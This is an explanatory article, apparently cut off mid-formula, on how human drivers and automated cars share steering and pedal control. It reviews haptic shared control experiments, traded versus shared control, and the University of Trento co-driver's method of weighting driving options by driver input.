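# Shared control between a driver and an automated car, and what the car should do with unsafe driver inputs

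## How a driver and an automated system can divide control of a car

In shared control of a car, a human driver and an automated system both act on the vehicle's motion at the same time. Shared control lies between ordinary driving, where the person does everything, and driverless operation, where the person is a passenger. Cars that gently steer back towards the middle of the lane already use a mild form of it. The driver and the system can call for different movements at the same time, but the car can make only one. Designers must decide in advance whose input counts if the driver's request is also dangerous.

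### Taking turns, acting together and overriding

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank first defined shared control in 1978, as human and machine working on the same task at the same time. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with traded control, in which the two work on the same task at different times. Cruise control is an example of traded control. The driver hands control of the speed to the system on the motorway and takes it back at the exit, so only one of them controls it at any moment. Lane-keeping assistance with a steering motor is shared control, because the motor and the driver turn the wheel at the same time.

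An override happens when the driver's input cancels or outweighs the system's, or the reverse. It can occur under either arrangement. For example, a driver can switch cruise control off by touching the brake pedal. The system can also override the driver, as when automatic emergency braking stops a car even though the driver has kept a foot on the accelerator.

Researchers draw the border of shared control in different places. Marcano and colleagues adopt a strict definition by David Abbink and others, under which both partners must act continuously on the same specific task, both must perceive and act, and each must be able to do the task alone in ideal circumstances. That leaves out a car that manages the speed while the driver steers, and also lane-departure warnings and antilock brakes. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, are more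 generous and count speed-for-the-car, steering-for-the-driver as sharing at the level of tasks. (Their introduction also prints the definitions of shared and traded control the wrong way round, which can trip up anyone who starts there.)

Authority is how far one partner's input determines what the vehicle does when the two disagree. The simplest formula for it, which appears in both reviews, is a weighted average:

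u = λ·u_a + (1 − λ)·u_d, with λ between 0 and 1

Here u_d is the driver's command, u_a is the automation's command and λ is the automation's share of authority. Suppose the driver steers 8 degrees left and the automation would go straight. With λ at 0.25 the wheels turn 6 degrees left, and with λ at 0.75 they turn 2 degrees left. Some designs raise λ as the time left before a collision or lane departure shrinks, or when the driver seems inattentive.

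### Who is responsible for driving: SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4

Most discussion of automated cars uses the levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose current definitions are in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). At Level 2, the system supports the driver with both steering and speed, but the person is still driving and must supervise constantly and step in when needed. At Level 3, the system drives under defined conditions, and the person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, the system also drives under defined conditions, but it does not need a person to take over to keep the risk down. Waymo's robotaxis are the usual example, and Božović (2026) treats them as Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*.

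A level of automation describes the roles that the design expects the driver and the system to play, regardless of what they actually do. SAE points out that a driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role.

The levels also affect what happens when the person asks for control back, for example by tugging at the wheel. Under the previous edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a Level 3 system was expected to hand over on request, because the person might have noticed a fault the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system could delay. In one of SAE's examples, a car in a high-speed convoy, with gaps too small for human reactions, might leave the convoy before handing over.

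The levels otherwise do little to establish whose input prevails when the driver and the system conflict. SAE excludes emergency braking from the taxonomy because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. A Level 2 driver who floors the accelerator in front of a wall is responsible for driving, but a separate safety system may or may not cut the power. The driver can therefore be responsible without having final authority over the car, which is one reason SAE discouraged loose talk of who "has control" in 2021.

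### The rider and the horse

Much of the research on shared driving goes back to *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), which came out of work at NASA. It started from the problem that automation in airliner cockpits had cut pilots' physical workload, but pilots often lost track of what the system was doing and why. Flemisch, Adams and colleagues wanted a vehicle that could do much of the work while the person stayed in physical contact with it.

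A driver and an automated car could share control much as a rider and a horse do. A cyclist crossing a crowded park cannot steer and read a map at once, and has to keep stopping. A mounted policeman can do both, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and the rider can feel what it is doing through the seat and reins. If the horse is unsure of the way, it may slow down and try to get the rider involved again. The rider directs the horse closely on a tight rein, but can loosen the reins to let it pick the path while he attends to something else, and can still correct it or shorten the reins. In a car, a motorised stick or steering wheel would replace the reins and transmit forces in both directions between the driver and the automated system.

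Under the 2003 proposal, the vehicle should support the user's wishes "unless there is good cause for deviation". When there is good cause, the user should be able to feel how serious the situation is and what the vehicle is about to do. If the user gives no direction, the vehicle should seek a safe condition, for instance by stopping.

The rule is attractive but difficult to apply, mainly because Flemisch and colleagues do not define "good cause". They also do not specify how to build such a system. They leave open whether tight and loose rein should be two distinct modes or the ends of a continuous scale, how to change between them, and whether driver and vehicle should ever contribute equally or one should lead at any given time. They also list technology that still had to mature, including software that acts sensibly on incomplete information and software that infers what the user intends.

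Some of this existed five years later. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) had ten people drive a winding 3.5-kilometre road in a simulator with a force-feedback sidestick. In the tight-rein setting, the stick pushed slightly towards the lane. In the loose-rein setting, it pushed much harder, and the driver only added some force in curves and to accelerate. A third setting was fully automatic, with the driver's hands off the stick. Drivers also did a visual search task, solving an average of 6.6 items when driving manually and 35.2 under full automation.

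At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. All five people driving in the loose-rein mode stayed on the road, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. All five people using full automation left the road. The paper describes the data as preliminary, with only five people in each group and no statistical analysis, but the difference was large and favours keeping the driver physically involved in control.

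The trial did not cover a driver who asks for something dangerous. The closest the 2008 work comes to addressing this is a suggestion that a driver who pushes past a certain force threshold means to leave the lane, which would let the driver override the system by pushing hard enough.

### Where the driver's input enters

The term "affordance" helps describe how such a car handles a driver's request. It means an action that the surroundings make possible, such as keeping the lane or moving into a free one. Affordances come and go with the traffic, so an empty left lane affords a lane change only until a van draws level.

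A safety constraint is a condition that the vehicle's predicted motion must satisfy, such as not touching an obstacle. Because it applies to predicted motion, it can rule out an input well before the car is close to an obstacle. For example, a car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. If a stopped lorry is 60 metres ahead, the driver can hold that speed for another 1.3 seconds and still stop short. After two seconds, only 20 metres remain and braking alone cannot prevent a collision. The constraint is also only as reliable as the estimates used to predict the motion. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop, so it would already be too late to avoid the lorry by braking.

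The driver's input can meet these constraints at three different points.

A driver and an automated system can share control by applying force to the same wheel or pedal, with the resulting movement sent to the vehicle. Wang and colleagues call this direct shared control. In an early lane-keeping system described by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation supplied about 80% of the force needed to stay on the road, and the driver supplied the rest. According to Marcano and colleagues, if the steering has a mechanical linkage, the driver has final authority as long as they apply enough force. With some effort, the driver can therefore still make a dangerous movement.

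The driver's input can also enter as a command that a computer then corrects. Steer-by-wire has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. The steering wheel works as a sensor and the computer sets the angle of the front wheels, so the automation can have final authority. The weighted average above applies to this arrangement; with a mechanical linkage, it is at best a way of thinking about how much each side contributes. But if the driver swerves left around a fallen branch, the automation would pass it on the right, and the two have equal weight, averaging sends the car straight into the branch. Another method changes the driver's command only if it would break a safety constraint, and then only as much as the constraints require.

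The driver's input can also act as a preference among the options of an agent, meaning software able to drive the car by itself. The agent works out which actions are available and gives each a value, and the driver's steering or pedal movement shifts those values. The University of Trento's co-driver is built on this idea. A slight pull to the left favours a lane change to the left if that lane is free. If a van is in that lane, the agent has already given the lane change a low value, so the car stays where it is. The drawback is that drivers can only select actions the agent has identified. If the software does not recognise a grass verge as somewhere to go, the driver cannot select it by steering harder.

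### Why an input may be unsafe

An unsafe input is a steering, pedal or spoken request that would create an unacceptable risk of harm if the car carried it out. Drivers make such requests for different reasons, and the reason affects how the car should respond.

A driver who means to brake but presses the accelerator has made a slip, and a car that cuts the power is doing what the driver wanted. A force threshold works worst for slips, because a driver who believes the accelerator is the brake has every reason to press harder as the car speeds up, and the system would treat the extra pressure as a deliberate override. People have debated what an accelerator press should be allowed to override since the fatal Tesla crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026.

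A driver who misjudges a gap when joining a motorway has a reasonable aim but has not noticed how fast the car behind is closing. If the automated system waits a few seconds for the next gap, the driver still gets almost everything they wanted. Briefly telling the driver why may be enough to end the disagreement, since the driver would not want this gap either after seeing the closing speed.

A warning adds little when a driver takes a deliberate risk, such as overtaking before a blind bend, because the driver already knows about the danger. Designers then have to decide whether the driver may accept that risk on behalf of the people coming round the bend, who have not agreed to it. They can set a firm limit or let the driver override the car by insisting. They need to define a firm limit carefully, since drivers also break rules deliberately for good reasons, such as crossing a solid line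 to give a fallen cyclist room.

If the driver is drunk, half asleep or taken ill, one bad input makes another more likely. The intervention has to last, because correcting the steering once and handing it back will not help much, and asking the driver for confirmation relies on their impaired judgement. Flemisch and colleagues already had the vehicle manoeuvre to a safe state if its operator was incapacitated, and SAE noted in 2021 that some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop when the driver gives no sign of supervising.

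Finally, an input may only look unsafe because the automated system's perception is incomplete. For example, a driver might swerve towards the shoulder to avoid a child between parked cars while the sensors report a clear lane. Blocking the swerve would then cause an accident. Level 2 systems in particular can recognise only some of what happens on a road, which is why SAE has the driver watch the road. According to Marcano and colleagues, automated vehicles have a better field of view, but human drivers are better at anticipating what is about to happen.

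The car can measure pedal travel and steering angle, but the reasons behind them have to be inferred. A driver might floor the accelerator because of a slip, a dare, a seizure, or the need to escape a lorry that is about to hit the car from behind. Marcano and colleagues draw general principles from the horse and similar comparisons, namely that the car should follow the driver's intention unless it leads to an unsafe condition, and should assist in proportion to the risk. These principles account for the size of the risk but not its cause, so a car following them would treat a driver who hit the accelerator while trying to brake the same as one who meant to accelerate. Circumstances can narrow the possibilities; for example, full throttle from a standstill in a parking space facing a wall is probably a slip. When circumstances don't help, slowing down is tolerable under most of these explanations,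 but not if the driver is trying to escape the lorry.

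## Sharing the steering wheel through force

In haptic shared control ("haptic" refers to touch), a driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel. Each applies a twisting force, or torque, and the wheel responds to the total. The basic version has no rule about unsafe inputs. If the driver and the motor push in opposite directions, the wheel follows the stronger torque, so the result depends largely on how hard the designers let the motor push.

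### From a desired angle to a torque

The automation first works out where the steering wheel should be. *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (Griffiths and Gillespie, 2005) describes a system at the University of Michigan that did this with an aim point. The software found the point on the road's centre line nearest to the car, set the aim point 10 metres further along the line, and calculated the steering angle that would point the front wheels at it.

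A motor then turns the gap between the desired angle and the actual one into torque:

τ_c = K·(θ_d − θ)

Here θ_d is the desired steering wheel angle, θ is the actual angle and K is the stiffness. The same formula describes a spring, so the wheel feels as if it is being sprung towards a target angle that changes with the road. Griffiths and Gillespie set K at 1.2 newton metres per radian (a radian is about 57 degrees) and capped the torque at 0.82 newton metres (N m), which a person can easily overcome.

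The driver feels this torque through the hands. If the driver knows how heavy the wheel should be in a given bend, the direction of an unexpected pull shows which way the automation is steering, and its strength shows how far the driver and the automation disagree. In *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, Griffiths and Gillespie compare the sensation to tyres rolling along ruts in the road. Drivers can relax their arms and let the wheel turn if they agree with the pull, or tense their arms and push back if they don't.

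The wheel then moves according to Newton's law for rotation:

J·θ̈ + b·θ̇ = τ_h + τ_c + τ_sa

The right side adds the torques from the driver's hands (τ_h), the motor (τ_c) and the tyres (τ_sa). The tyres tend to straighten the steering wheel when the car is moving. On the left side, J is the steering wheel's inertia, b is its damping, and θ̇ and θ̈ are its speed and acceleration. The steering wheel's angle sets the angle of the front wheels, and so the path of the car.

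### Overpowering the guidance

Suppose the automation has not detected an obstacle ahead. Its target is straight ahead, so θ_d is zero, but the driver wants to turn the wheel 30 degrees (0.52 radians) to the left. This example uses the Michigan spring and assumes, for illustration, that the tyres pull the wheel back with 1.0 N m per radian.

At 30 degrees the motor pushes back with 1.2 × 0.52, or 0.63 N m, and the tyres with 0.52 N m, so the driver needs 1.15 N m to hold the wheel there. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a force of 6 newtons at the rim, about the weight of 600 grams. The driver can easily overpower the guidance.

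But drivers have to notice that they need the extra force. Without assistance, 0.52 N m would hold the wheel at 30 degrees. With the motor pushing back, the same torque turns it only about 14 degrees, which may not be enough to clear the obstacle. The motor's torque is capped at 0.82 N m, which it reaches when the two angles differ by 39 degrees. Beyond that, its resistance stays the same however far the driver turns.

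The driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, with a stiffness K_h around the angle the driver wants, θ_h. Leaving out the tyres and the cap, the wheel settles where the two springs balance:

θ = (K_h·θ_h + K·θ_d) / (K_h + K)

This is the weighted average from the previous section, with the automation's share λ equal to K / (K_h + K). Here, however, drivers can change λ at any moment by tensing or relaxing their arms.

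### The Michigan experiments

Griffiths and Gillespie tested the system on eleven people aged 20 to 63 in a simple simulator with a computer monitor and a motorised wheel. The car travelled at a constant 15 mph (24 km/h) along a winding two-kilometre course. Participants had to follow the centre line while steering around cylinders placed on it. The automation could not detect the cylinders, so avoiding them was up to the driver.

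Each person drove six five-minute runs, one with assistance and one without under each of three conditions. In the first, they only drove. In the second, the screen stayed blank unless they pressed a key for a one-second glimpse of the road. In the third, they also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had just played a tone.

| Condition | Typical sideways error, without → with assistance | Obstacles hit, without → with assistance |
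|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 0.52 m → 0.36 m | 0.6% → 2.8% |
| Road visible only on request | 1.02 m → 0.67 m | 1.7% → 6.0% |
| Locating tones while driving | 0.62 m → 0.37 m | 3.4% → 4.3% |

With assistance, drivers followed the line better in all three conditions. They also asked for 29% fewer glimpses of the road and responded to the tones 18 milliseconds sooner, so they seem to have had some attention to spare.

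However, they hit more obstacles. The increase was statistically significant in the first two conditions but not the third. The guidance always pulled the car back to the centre of the road, where the obstacles were. Griffiths and Gillespie call this a clear drawback of the assistance, and suggest adding collision warnings or switching the guidance off when a collision is imminent.

The motor in these trials was weak, and the drivers knew that it did not account for obstacles. They could easily overpower it and nearly always did. Even so, mistaken guidance made some collisions more likely, so the driver's ability to overpower the motor is not enough to ensure safety.

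### Authority that rises near the edge of the lane

A constant stiffness is a compromise, because a stiff wheel keeps the car closer to the intended path but also resists drivers who take a bend a little wide, which many people do safely. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, tried to avoid this by making the stiffness depend on the danger. Their controller, developed at Delft University of Technology, keeps the wheel soft in the middle of the lane and stiffens it as the car approaches the edge.

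The controller measures danger by the time to line crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if its motion didn't change. For example, a car whose wheels are 0.9 metres from the line, drifting towards it at 0.6 metres per second, has 1.5 seconds. The actual calculation also allows for the curve of the road and a range of possible turning rates, and gives separate times for the left and right.

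When the car is more than two seconds from the line, the steering stiffness is 0.0085 N m per degree, the same as in manual driving. Below two seconds, it rises smoothly to three times that value, 0.0255 N m per degree, when the car reaches the line. Zwaan and colleagues chose two seconds partly because earlier research had found that drivers on straight roads make corrections at about 1.3 seconds on average. They set the upper limit by trial and error at the highest multiple that drivers would accept without complaint.

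The symmetric version stiffens the wheel in both directions, which can also hinder a driver who is steering away from the edge. The asymmetric version uses the time to line crossing on the side the driver is pushing towards, so it stiffens the wheel against a move towards the nearby line but not against a move away from it.

Fourteen people drove a 7.3-kilometre simulated road at 24 metres per second (86 km/h), with lanes that alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide. Each drove manually, with a constantly soft wheel, with a constantly stiff one and with both adaptive versions. In the narrow sections, the stiff wheel produced significantly more conflict torque (torque the driver and motor apply against each other) than either adaptive version. Safety margins, based on the lowest 10% of times to line crossing, did not differ significantly between the controllers.

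Zwaan and colleagues conclude that adaptive authority keeps the safety benefit of a stiff wheel with less conflict. The reduction in conflict is well supported, but the trial did not show that the stiff wheel had a safety benefit, because the soft wheel did not have significantly worse margins either. Fourteen people driving normally may have been too few, and too careful, to reveal a benefit. The torque also sometimes changed abruptly in the narrow sections because the estimated time to line crossing jumped.

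A system can also reduce its own authority when the driver steers against it. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) describes a lane-keeping system designed not to resist a driver who is changing lanes. The controller multiplies the driver's torque and the system's torque each by the car's sideways speed, then averages each result over a short period. If the driver's value is positive and the system's is negative, the car is moving the way the driver is pushing while the motor pushes the other way, so the controller reduces its own strength. Once that strength falls to 30% of normal, the controller treats the driver's resistance as a decision to change lanes and moves its target to the centre of the next lane. In a simulator study, the method allowed smooth lane changes and improved lane keeping.

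When a driver near the line pulls steadily to the left, the Delft controller resists more, while the one that Nishimura and colleagues built resists progressively less. More resistance is better if the driver is drowsy, but less is better if the driver is overtaking a lorry. Neither design accounts for traffic in the next lane.

Other researchers adjust the automation's share of control to the driver's performance. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) bases that share on elapsed time and how well the driver is steering during a takeover. In principle, this could delay returning full control to someone who is steering badly.

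### Shared torque against traded control

Most Level 2 cars on sale keep manual and automated steering separate instead of sharing the wheel in this way, according to Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura of the steering supplier JTEKT in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems). In this override strategy, the driver's torque acts as a switch between the two. Researchers have published many studies of such takeovers and of shared control, but in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) found only a few that tested the two side by side.

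George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) have since added one in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Meaningful human control is the idea that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it affects or serves, and that responsibility for its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person. The researchers examined how far drivers felt they had such control, and whether their feelings matched what they did at the wheel.

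Twenty-four people took part, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, all from the student and research community at Delft. They wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a two-lane country road at a constant 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. They repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the opposite lane, where other vehicles were coming towards them.

After practising, each person drove once manually, then four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, any driver torque above 0.2 N m cut the automation's authority to zero. On a 38-centimetre wheel, that is about one newton at the rim, so a light tug was enough to override the automation. The automation returned gradually after the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second.

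In both automated modes, the car followed a prerecorded path that led into a motorcyclist on every run, and no alarm sounded. The experimenters had warned participants that the system might make mistakes and told them to step in when it did.

After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These covered whether they had enough control, whether the car understood them, whether they understood the car, whether they and the car worked together, and how responsible, safe and trusting they felt. The simulator recorded measures including reaction time, steering effort, torque conflicts and distance from the recorded path. At the end, participants also described good and bad moments in their own words.

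George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes and found four. Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), took over more often (by 1.37) and applied less peak torque (by 0.57). They also kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist (by 0.35, p = 0.03). The modes did not differ detectably in torque conflict, how often drivers reversed their steering, ride smoothness or distance from the recorded path.

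The two largest differences are hard to interpret, because the study measured reactions and takeovers differently in each mode. Under shared control, a reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the motor's, so a firm grip could register as a quick reaction without any decision to intervene. Under traded control, a reaction began when authority switched to the driver. Time to collision does not have this problem and bears more directly on safety, but the advantage there was modest, and p = 0.03 is weak evidence when it comes from one of eight comparisons.

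Peak torque was lower under shared control, even though 0.2 N m was enough to disengage the automation under traded control. This is possibly because drivers who are already steering make small corrections early, while those who have been watching make a larger one late. Consistent with this, participants complained that takeovers under traded control were abrupt and that they had to readjust afterwards.

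Drivers rated shared control higher than traded control for having enough control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory and were not corrected for the number of tests. Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, and the ratings did not differ significantly. One participant felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel seemed to force a move, and another did under traded control when not holding the wheel.

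The data confirmed only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings. The more the driver's torque opposed the motor's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car followed the same kind of recorded path throughout and did not adapt to the driver, so low resistance alone may make a system seem attentive. Another link was the opposite of the prediction, with slower reactions going together with a stronger sense of control. A driver's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how promptly they will act.

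The study supports shared torque for catching the automation's mistakes, but it tested a small, uniform group in a simulator and used deliberately basic versions of both modes. It offers less evidence about unsafe drivers because in every failure the human was right and the automation was wrong. George and colleagues leave the reverse case to future research.

### When the driver is the one making the mistake

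The main objection to haptic shared control as a form of protection is that a driver who can overpower the automation to correct it can also overpower it to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Designers can make the guidance stiffer, but then it will also resist drivers who are right and annoy those who are just driving in their own way.

In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of mistake. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 10 metres per second along a road with ten obstacles. On each run, the driver could not see two of the obstacles and the automation could not detect two others. The participants knew this, but not which obstacles were affected.

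The participants drove under three arrangements. With "autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button. With "active safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over the wheel by force. With haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both steered throughout. The table shows the share of obstacles hit.

| Arrangement | Invisible to the driver | Undetected by the automation | Apparent to both |
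|---|---|---|---|
| Active safety | 28.8% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Haptic shared control | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Autopilot | 6.1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Drivers on their own would have hit every invisible obstacle, so all three arrangements helped. But with active safety they still hit 19 out of 66. The automation tried to steer around the obstacle, but drivers who saw only an empty road often would not let go of the wheel and unknowingly kept the car on course for a collision.

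Active safety used a stiffer setting than haptic shared control, yet drivers overrode it far more often. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute shared control's success to the fact that it acts gradually, so the driver feels the automation working all the time and can choose when to yield. This explanation fits the results, but the drivers had also been told that some obstacles were invisible, which gave them good reason to trust an unexplained pull. On an ordinary road, where such a pull is rare, they might well resist it. Each partner avoided every obstacle it could detect when driving alone, so the few collisions in the last column came from sharing control.

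Haptic guidance can help in an emergency when the driver sees the danger. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and 21.2% when driving manually.

Adaptive authority partly answers the objection. If the wheel stiffens only when the margin is small, and only towards the danger, drivers meet little resistance during ordinary driving and more when they are about to make a mistake. Conflict torques fell in the Delft trial, which supports the claim about ordinary driving. But even at the maximum stiffness, a driver holding the wheel 30 degrees from the controller's target would face only about 0.77 N m, or 4 newtons at the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel, so anyone determined to leave the lane could do so. The maximum was based on what drivers would tolerate,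 and one high enough to stop a determined driver would also stop drivers with a good reason to cross the line.

JTEKT's engineers propose a different way to avoid the trade-off between firm guidance and freedom for the driver. Their controller converts the driver's torque into a change in steering angle and adds it to the automation's target angle. A stiff inner controller then follows the combined target. The car tracks its path accurately when the driver leaves the wheel alone but still responds when the driver pushes on it. To change lanes, the driver pushes through an initial resistance, and the system then guides the car into the next lane.

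Fuchs and colleagues argue that this makes blind-spot intervention unnecessary, because a driver who starts the manoeuvre by hand will presumably have checked the traffic. That seems too optimistic, because drivers who have misjudged a gap will push through the resistance just as confidently as those who judged it correctly, and the system would then help them into the occupied lane.

De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether shared or traded control is the better route to safe roads, but they agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. Their disagreement is about ordinary driving, and an emergency may call for something else. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that active safety would have performed very differently with steer-by-wire, because the car could have swerved without turning the wheel in the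 driver's hands. Returning control to the driver afterwards might then take longer.

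## How the Trento co-driver weights its choices by the driver's input

*The Biasing of Action Selection Produces Emergent Human-Robot Interactions in Autonomous Driving* (Da Lio, Donà and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of Trento's co-driver, software that can drive by itself and gives extra weight to whichever of its own options fit the driver's input. If an option has a value of zero because it would cause a collision, multiplying it by the extra weight leaves it at zero. The steering wheel and pedals are inert and do not move the car directly, so a determined driver cannot overpower the co-driver as they could a motor that turns the same steering wheel.

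The Trento design is one proposal for building a car that works with its driver as a horse does with its rider.

### Guessing the goal behind an action

Suppose a driver switches on the right indicator in a country that drives on the right. In the rightmost lane of a motorway, the driver may want to stop in the emergency lane. Near a junction, the driver probably wants to turn right. On a street with cars parked along the kerb, the driver may be looking for a space and about to slow almost to a stop.

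One way to infer a driver's intentions is to learn which patterns of action usually come before each manoeuvre, an approach Da Lio and colleagues call action-to-goal. But the same pattern means different things in different places, so the car would need a separate classifier for each kind of setting.

In the alternative, goal-to-action, the software lists the goals that the surroundings allow. It then works out what a driver pursuing each goal would do and compares that with what the driver is doing. At a junction with no emergency lane or parking spaces, a right turn is the only goal that explains why the driver is signalling right.

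The co-driver can infer the driver's goal only if its software identifies roughly the same options as the driver and plans for them in a similar way. If the driver's real goal is not among the software's options, the software will attribute the driver's action to another goal or to none.

The Trento co-driver must assign a value to every option in order to drive. The driver's input shifts those values, and the co-driver acts on the result without separately estimating what the driver intends. Earlier robotics systems instead ran a separate predictive model for each possible goal and accumulated evidence about which one a person was pursuing. Plebe, Rosati Papini and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed cognition for collaboration between human drivers and self-driving cars*, expect the driver's ranking of the options to match the software's most of the time. If so, the input matters mainly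 when the driver has a preference or a destination that the software has no information about.

An accidental tug on the wheel has the same effect as a deliberate one of the same size, because the procedure does not take into account why the driver moved it.

### Giving each possible action a value

The underlying driving agent came out of Dreams4Cars, an EU-funded research project. *Agent Architecture for Adaptive Behaviours in Autonomous Driving* (Da Lio, Donà and colleagues, 2020) bases the agent on neuroscientist Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the brain prepares several possible actions at once, and they compete for control of the body. The level of neural activity for each action reflects its expected value, known as salience.

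The agent's affordances are corridors that the car could drive along. There are up to four:

- the current lane
- the lane to the left
- the lane to the right
- the whole drivable road, including its edges

The corridor for a lane change includes both the current lane and the new one, since the car has to cross between them. If the line between the lanes is solid, that lane change is not on the list. The whole road is always on the list but has a very low weight, so the agent breaks lane rules only when there is no safe way forward in the legal lanes.

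At each moment the agent chooses a steering rate, r, and a longitudinal jerk, j. The steering rate is how quickly the curve of the car's path tightens or straightens. The jerk is how quickly the car's acceleration changes, so a positive jerk at steady speed means starting to accelerate. In the 2020 version, the agent considers 41 values of each, or 1,681 pairs, with the values spaced more closely around zero, where control needs to be precise.

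Every pair gets a salience for each affordance:

s_i(r₀, j₀) = sup { V_i(u) : r(0) = r₀, j(0) = j₀ }  (1)

Here i is the affordance, and r₀ and j₀ are the steering rate and jerk to apply now. A plan u specifies the steering rate r(t) and jerk j(t) at every later time t, and V_i(u) is the value of that plan for affordance i. The salience of the pair (r₀, j₀) is the highest value ("sup", or supremum) that any plan starting with that pair can reach.

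V_i(u) depends on the probability that the car will stay inside the corridor for long enough, given that its response to the controls is slightly unpredictable. It also depends on travel time, subject to speed limits and comfort, for instance in bends.

The same pair can have very different saliences for different affordances. For example, starting to steer gently left is a good beginning for a move to the left lane but a poor one for staying in the current lane, because even the best plan for staying has to undo it soon.

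Working out the best plan for every pair and corridor twenty times a second would take a lot of computing. In *Complex self-driving behaviors emerging from affordance competition in layered control architectures*, Da Lio, Cherubini and colleagues describe a simpler calculation that scores the steering rate and the jerk separately, then multiplies the two scores. The steering score is proportional to the time until the probability of leaving the corridor passes a low threshold, minus two seconds. A steering rate that leaves five seconds therefore scores six times as high as one that leaves two and a half. This measure is similar to the time to line crossing that the Delft steering controller uses.

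The jerk score comes from a model of how people accelerate and brake. Multiplying the two scores assumes that steering and braking hardly affect each other. This assumption is reasonable in ordinary driving but less so in a violent swerve, when the tyres have limited grip for both.

### Removing actions that lead to a collision

These values are for an empty road. To account for other road users, the agent predicts where each one will be at a series of future times and finds the pairs that would bring the car to the same place at the same time. It then lowers the salience of those pairs, which is called inhibition. The salience falls to zero if a collision is highly probable, but only partway if the car would just pass uncomfortably close.

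The co-driver predicts an object's path from its motion, regardless of right of way. In one simulation by Da Lio and colleagues, a pedestrian was still crossing when the light turned green for the car. The pedestrian's predicted path kept the forward actions inhibited, so the car waited, even though it had no specific rule for pedestrians who cross on red.

Partial inhibition keeps a risky action available in case everything else is worse. In another simulation, a vehicle dropped a traffic cone in front of the car on a busy motorway at 60 km/h. The agent slowed at first, then, a second and a half after the cone fell, moved partly towards the right lane and squeezed between the two lanes of traffic. It did this even though a car close behind on that side had partly inhibited the move. If every close pass had a salience of zero, the agent could not have chosen this one.

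### Combining the options and choosing

The agent then merges the separate sets of values into one:

s(r₀, j₀) = max ( w_i · s_i(r₀, j₀) ), i ∈ affordances  (2)

The weight w_i shows how strongly the agent favours affordance i. For each pair, the agent multiplies each affordance's salience by its weight and takes the largest result as the pair's combined salience. It then picks the pair with the highest combined salience, identifies the affordance that produced that value, and works out the rest of the path.

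The co-driver takes a maximum, which selects a single manoeuvre, rather than a weighted average, which can blend two reasonable manoeuvres into an unreasonable one. If a fallen branch is ahead, it picks one side to pass on, and the driver's input can change which side.

Picking the highest value at every instant can make the car keep switching between two nearly equal options, because sensor noise changes which one ranks higher. In a simulated return to the right lane after overtaking, this rule made the steering waver. Da Lio and colleagues instead use a statistical test that adds up evidence over time, and the car acts once one option is far enough ahead or a deadline passes. This delayed the decision by 0.10 to 0.15 seconds and stopped the wavering.

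The process repeats every 50 milliseconds. The agent commits only to the pair it is applying now, so it can abandon a lane change as soon as the traffic or the driver's input changes.

The weights were originally a way to give the agent habits and traffic rules. For example, Da Lio and colleagues wrote a motorway rule that favoured the right lane if it was fast enough, and otherwise the left lane if that was faster than the current one. They ran 50 simulated five-kilometre drives with the rule and 50 without it. The rule cut the share of time the car spent held up behind slower vehicles from 74.5% to 50.5%, and raised its average speed from 96.7 to 109.5 km/h.

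The rule did not check whether there was room to change lanes, because inhibition would reject the change if another vehicle was in the way. Driver input works the same way, except that the preference comes from the driver's hands and feet instead of a rule.

### How the pedals and steering wheel change the weights

The pedals apply a weight to every pair according to its jerk:

s′(r₀, j₀) = s(r₀, j₀) · (g − b) · k · j₀  (4)

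Here s′ is the new salience, and g and b are how far the driver has pressed the accelerator and the brake, from 0 to 1. The constant k sets the strength of the effect. Pressing the accelerator is meant to favour pairs with high positive jerk, and pressing the brake to favour pairs with negative jerk.

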